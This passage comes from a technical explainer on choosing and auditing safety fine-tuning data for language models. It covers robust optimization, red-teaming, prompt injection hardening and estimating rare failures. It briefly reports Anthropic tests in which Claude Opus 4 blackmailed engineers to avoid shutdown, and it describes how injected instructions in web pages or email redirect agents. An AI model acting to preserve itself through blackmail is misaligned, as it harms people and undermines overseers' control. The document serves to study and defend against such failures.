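Self-paced learning minimises the first part, and CVaR minimises the second when η equals λ. Ordinary training minimises both.

With α = 2%, CVaR trains on the 20 hardest examples in the worked pool, the same 4 disguised and 16 rare cases that a rule keeping the easiest 98% would discard. Their average loss is about 3.05, slightly above the rare group's average of 3. Zhai and colleagues prove that CVaR is never lower than the worst group's average loss when α is the smallest group's share of the pool. Keeping CVaR low therefore keeps every group's average loss low, without anyone having to identify the groups.

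But if the pool also contains 20 common requests with wrong answers and losses around 5, those requests make up almost all of the worst 2%, and the rare cases drop out of training again.

Zhai and colleagues showed the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and a related method were less accurate and less stable than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group. When the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, about a fifth of the data, both methods became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly worse, while the other two methods became much worse.

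DORO, their remedy, drops a set share of the examples, starting with those that have the highest losses, and then averages the highest losses among the rest. They report that it did better than the plain versions on three datasets. But the share must be at least as large as the true share of outliers, which developers rarely know. In the worked pool, dropping just 2% would remove 16 of the 20 rare cases before averaging.

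Dropping the examples with the highest losses may not remove the outliers either. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives an example of estimating the average of some points when a cluster of false points has pulled the first estimate towards itself. The false points then have lower losses than many valid ones, so trimming tends to keep them, and the next estimate moves even closer to them. Using a model trained on held-out data, as is done for reducible loss, is one way to tell high-loss outliers from rare valid cases, provided the held-out data include the rare group.

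Two recent papers apply the same idea to language-model safety. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a requirement for every example instead of choosing a worst share. The model's probability of refusing must be above a minimum for each harmful prompt and below a maximum for each harmless one. Each example has its own weight, which rises while the model fails the requirement and falls once the model meets it. In a test on Llama-7B, the average violation among the worst 5% of examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the requirement applied only to the average. The model refused all the unsafe prompts in a held-out test, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods that reached the same refusal rate.

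A wrong label could do serious damage here, because the example's weight keeps rising until the model gives the wrong response. Hounie and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed version in which an example can miss its requirement but incurs a penalty. On another set of test prompts, 96% of responses were harmless with the strict version, 77% with a mild relaxation and 60% with a looser one. The relaxed models stayed closer to the original helpful model, but the results suggest that the relaxation also lets valid examples miss their requirements merely because they are hard.

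*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores. For any level of harm, the trained model should be no more likely to exceed it than a reference model. The paper reports greater robustness to safety violations than training on the average score, with competitive helpfulness. The method depends less on correct written answers, but errors in the harm scores could still skew the training.

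### A 1,000-example allocation

STAR-1 shows what happens when a strict label check comes before balancing. Wang, Tu and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one under a written policy for its type of harm, and GPT-4o scored the answers on three criteria. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. To reach 1,000, the researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

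(share of examples from its source) × (share of examples in its category)

They never removed an example whose source or category had a below-average share.

The label check was worthwhile. Two models gave safe answers 76.0% and 83.9% of the time when trained on 1,000 lower-scoring examples, compared with 90.3% and 93.3% when trained on the top-scoring ones. But the balancing rule can only protect examples that pass the check. If a rare category starts with 200 prompts and they pass at the overall rate of about 6%, only about 12 are left.

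The following plan is hypothetical. It sets the quotas first and treats a failed check as a reason to repair an example.

| Part of the set | Places |
|---|---|
| Eight types of harm, 50 each | 400 |
| Harmless look-alikes, 50 for each type of harm | 400 |
| Extra examples of the most severe harms | 100 |
| Prompts from anywhere that add uncovered features | 100 |

If malware is one of the eight types, it gets at least 50 places. A random sample of 1,000 of the prompts that Kumar, Smith and Yadav used would contain about 21 malware requests and 274 involving hate, harassment or violence. The developer can use the 100 extra places to take severity into account.

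For each type of harm, the developer selects ten prompts that the model already handles and 40 that it sometimes or always fails on, choosing both sets for coverage. The ten easy prompts give the model a starting point, and the other 40 reflect the finding that training on a model's failures does more to prevent attacks.

The next step is to check the labels without using loss. An automatic judge alone isn't enough, because at the error rate Kumar, Smith and Yadav found in GPT-4o-mini's "safe" verdicts, 50 approved answers would include six or seven bad ones. A person could read all 1,000 answers in about 33 hours at two minutes each. If a prompt is useful but its answer is wrong, the reviewer writes a new answer so that a rare category doesn't lose its place to a common one.

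In the last step, the developer samples the model's responses and sorts each part of the set from easiest to hardest, based on how often the model responds harmfully to attacks and how often it refuses look-alikes. The 400 places for types of harm count as eight parts, and so do the 400 for look-alikes. The first round trains on the easiest fifth of every part, and each of the next four rounds adds another fifth. The developer then trains for five more passes over the whole set. The learning rate starts to fall only after the hardest fifth has been added.

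| Fifth of each part | Passes in the first five rounds | Passes afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Hardest | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The 50 core places for malware make up 5% of the training examples in every round. If the developer had instead sorted all 1,000 examples by difficulty in one list, and the model found every malware request hard, the early rounds would have included no malware requests. The hardest fifth of the set still gets only 15% of the total passes, but a few more passes over the full set would bring its share closer to 20%.

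An attack that fits none of the eight types can enter only through the last 100 places. Suppose the pool contains five examples of such an attack, and they activate features that no other examples do. One of the five will probably get in, but the other four probably won't, because the first has already covered their features.

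## Finding missing cases and checking the result

Quotas and coverage rules, like all selection rules, can only choose among the examples in the pool. If the pool has no example of some attack, the training losses will not show that it is missing.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a gap of this kind. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data came from ordinary chats, none of which showed the model working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as an email account. In fictional tests where the model did act as an agent, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid a shutdown. When Anthropic later put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of its alignment training, misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more passes over the same data would probably not have helped.

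Anthropic added tool descriptions and varied background instructions to some of the chat examples. The model then improved faster on the agent tests, although none of the examples required it to use a tool. The gain was small but significant.

### Red-teaming as a source of cases

The usual way to find missing cases is to try to make the model fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a deliberately simple task in which one model continued short stories and a classifier had to block any continuation where a character got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier let through, and the researchers added these to its training data and retrained it. Over three rounds, they added 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word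 changes.

This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant. Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions, so these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

A test on 100,033 new snippets of ordinary stories showed none of this progress. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 snippets that described an injury.

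Developers now feed red-team findings into training on a much larger scale. Their public accounts mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent reads. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing injections from an automated red-teaming system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the company's browser agent against an automated attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail", which is the opposite of small-loss selection. OpenAI released a new version of the agent's model as a result.

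According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), human red-teamers find valuable examples but cannot produce the volume and variety that training needs, so the company automated the work. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while they learned to resist it. In scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the largest version now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

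That is a very low rate, but GPT-5.6 trained against this same attacker, and a different one might succeed more often. Some classes of attack may also succeed more often than the average. For one class, OpenAI says only that the success rate is below 10%, down from more than 95% on GPT-5.1. Google DeepMind warns that testing a defence only against fixed attacks gives a false sense of security, because real attackers adapt.

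### Auditing the selection

A loss-based filter can discard rare hard cases that red-teamers have already found, because the correct response to a successful attack will often have a high loss. This wastes a lot of work, since failures take longer to find as a model improves. At 26 minutes each, 78 discarded examples represent about 34 hours of a contractor's time.

A developer can detect the problem by logging three things for each category: the share of examples selected, the number of training passes they received, and the reason for each rejection. Here is a hypothetical log for a pool of 10,000 examples and five rounds of training, with λ frozen at the end:

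| Category | In pool | Selected at least once | Passes per pool example | Rejected as duplicate | Rejected for wrong answer | Rejected for high loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 7,000 | 6,600 (94%) | 4.4 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Fraud | 1,500 | 1,320 (88%) | 3.9 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Malware | 800 | 680 (85%) | 3.5 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 600 | 480 (80%) | 3.0 | 24 | 18 | 78 |
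| New disguise from red-teaming | 100 | 12 (12%) | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 78 |

The developer kept 91% of the pool, and the loss threshold removed only 3.3%. But the threshold removed 78% of the examples of the new disguise, which made up 1% of the pool and received about 0.05% of the training passes.

The right response depends on why an example was rejected. Duplicates need no action as long as one copy remains, but wrong answers need correcting. Someone should read the examples rejected for high loss, at least in categories where the rejection rate is unusually high. Reading all 78 examples of the new disguise would take less than three hours at two minutes each. If most are valid, the developer should put them back and reconsider the threshold. Some logs will also need the reason "no safe response available", for prompts like those Gupta and colleagues dropped because the model always failed.

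The choice of categories can also hide missing cases. If the developer had filed the new disguise under fraud, the log would show 1,332 of 1,600 fraud examples selected, or 83%, which looks unremarkable. Labelling each example with the red-team exercise that produced it, as well as its type of harm, would avoid this, even for an attack that nobody has named yet.

The log should cover each round separately, so the developer can tell whether a category entered late or still has no passes when λ freezes.

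### What zero failures can show

The audit covers only the training data, so testing is needed to show what the model learned. An average score can be high even when the model fails every request of a rare type.

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

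(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.1%. If users send a million such requests a day, this bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound stays at zero until a test finds at least one failure.

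Most public safety tests are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a perfect result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that fails on one request in a thousand would pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time.

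The bound also applies only to the kind of request that the test samples at random. Sampling 30 responses to each of 100 prompts gives 3,000 responses but little evidence about a 101st prompt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that the zero or near-zero results developers report count different things. One comes from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counts tasks on which an attacker had 30 tries. The paper also warns that "0%" may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't state the number of trials or how it rounded. A rate reported as 0.0% could be anything below 0.05%, or up to 500 failures per million requests.

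Errors by the judge weaken the bound further. If an automatic judge misses half of all harmful responses and flags none in 3,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.2%.

Testing on real requests gives a better idea of how often a model will fail in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 types of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use.

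They compared this simulation method with OpenAI's tests on prompts that had caused failures in the past. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. So a set of hard cases can be excellent for finding failures but a poor guide to how common they are.

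The simulation's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, but for one behaviour in GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real figure was 35.2. It also cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

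### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) argues that some events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use, because people use these models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) shows how easily a small test misses such events. In its experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

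Collecting 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference, a technique known as importance sampling:

1. Compare the model's hidden states on safe and unsafe examples, and use the average difference to steer the model towards harmful responses.
2. Keep the steered model close to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
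3. Try different settings on a tenth of the prompts, and keep the one that should give the least noisy estimates.
4. Sample responses to each prompt from the steered model, and have a judge model mark each one as harmful or not.
5. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Add up the weights and divide by the number of samples.

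In symbols, with k sampled responses x_i,

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability for the response, and q is the steered model's.

For example, suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times. 500 samples from it have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response. If the steered model responds harmfully half the time, 500 samples from it contain about 250 harmful responses. On average, each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, so it gets a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate.

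The weights vary, though, and a single large one can ruin the estimate, which is why steps 2 and 3 matter. If one of the 250 responses had a weight of 1, it would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true risk.

Angell and colleagues report that the method matches estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The evidence is stronger for more common failures, because at a risk of one in 10,000 the ordinary samples contain only one harmful response on average, and the comparison left out prompts for which they contained none.

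The method estimates how often the judge would mark a response as harmful, so it also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the true risk is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high, however many samples the developer takes. The estimate will also leave out any kind of harm that the judge never recognises. A person should therefore read at least the responses with the largest weights and a sample of those the judge marked as safe.

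Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

They also used the estimates from 30% of these paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the method could predict the risk from a new type of attack.

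The method also requires access to the model's weights and a steered model that produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested what happens when this last condition fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then steered it by reversing the change fine-tuning had made to its token probabilities until insecure code became common. On one task, direct counting put the failure rate at about 0.012%, but importance sampling gave less than a fiftieth of that. The steered model had written none of the insecure programs that the fine-tuned model produced. Importance sampling can't recover a type of failure that is missing from its samples, and data selection has the same limit because a selection rule can only choose cases already in the pool.

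Their own method measures the failure rate where failures are common, estimates how quickly it falls as the model moves back towards the fine-tuned version, and extends that trend. With about 1,000 labelled responses per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. On the task where importance sampling failed, the estimate was only 31% too high. On the same task, the estimate for a version of the model saved earlier in fine-tuning was five times too high, probably because the trend did not continue in a straight line. The tests covered only short pieces of code. Steering the model as Angell and colleagues do might have produced some of the missing failures.

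An outside auditor may have no access to a model's weights or probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only prompts and responses. It keeps the prompts that draw the most extreme responses, generates similar ones and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 responses, but the researchers tested it on overlong and repetitive text, using artificial prompts. They caution that their figures do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

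### Checks that need separate data

The selection audit uses the training pool. The other checks need data that was not involved in selection, ideally of a different kind.

Training on scenarios very similar to Anthropic's blackmail tests reduced blackmail considerably but did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

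In a related experiment, Anthropic sampled responses to test-like scenarios and trained only on those in which the model had behaved well. This cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics cut it to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, achieved the same improvement and also gave better results on the broader assessment. Without that assessment, the last two datasets would have looked equally good.

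| Check | Data to use |
|---|---|
| Choosing λ and when to freeze it | A validation set outside the training pool, with enough rare cases to affect the choice |
| Attack success and over-refusal after training | Types of attack and look-alike that played no part in training or in choosing settings |
| How often the model will fail in use | A random sample of real requests |
| The risk of very rare failures | Prompts outside the training pool, each in several wordings |

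To test attack success, a developer should hold back whole types of attack from training. If a red team finds 20 variants of one attack and the developer splits them at random between training and testing, the model trains on close relatives of the test prompts. A good result then shows little about attacks the model has not seen. The held-out set for reducible loss cannot serve as the final test, because it has already influenced which examples the model trained on. The same applies to any test set the developer has used to adjust the threshold.

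It is also a good idea to use a different judge for the final test than for filtering the training data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav used GPT-4o-mini both to filter their training pairs and to judge the trained models. If GPT-4o-mini regularly mistakes one kind of harmful response for a safe one, that kind could enter the training data and then go undetected in the test. They did compare its judgments with human ones, but on only 200 responses, which may have included few or no rare cases.

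Holding back test data is hardest for the rarest attacks. If a red team has found only five examples, keeping two for testing leaves three for training, and a model that passes both tests could still have a failure rate as high as 78%. It is probably better to train on all five, then ask the red team to find new versions of the attack and record how long that takes, as Ziegler and colleagues did.
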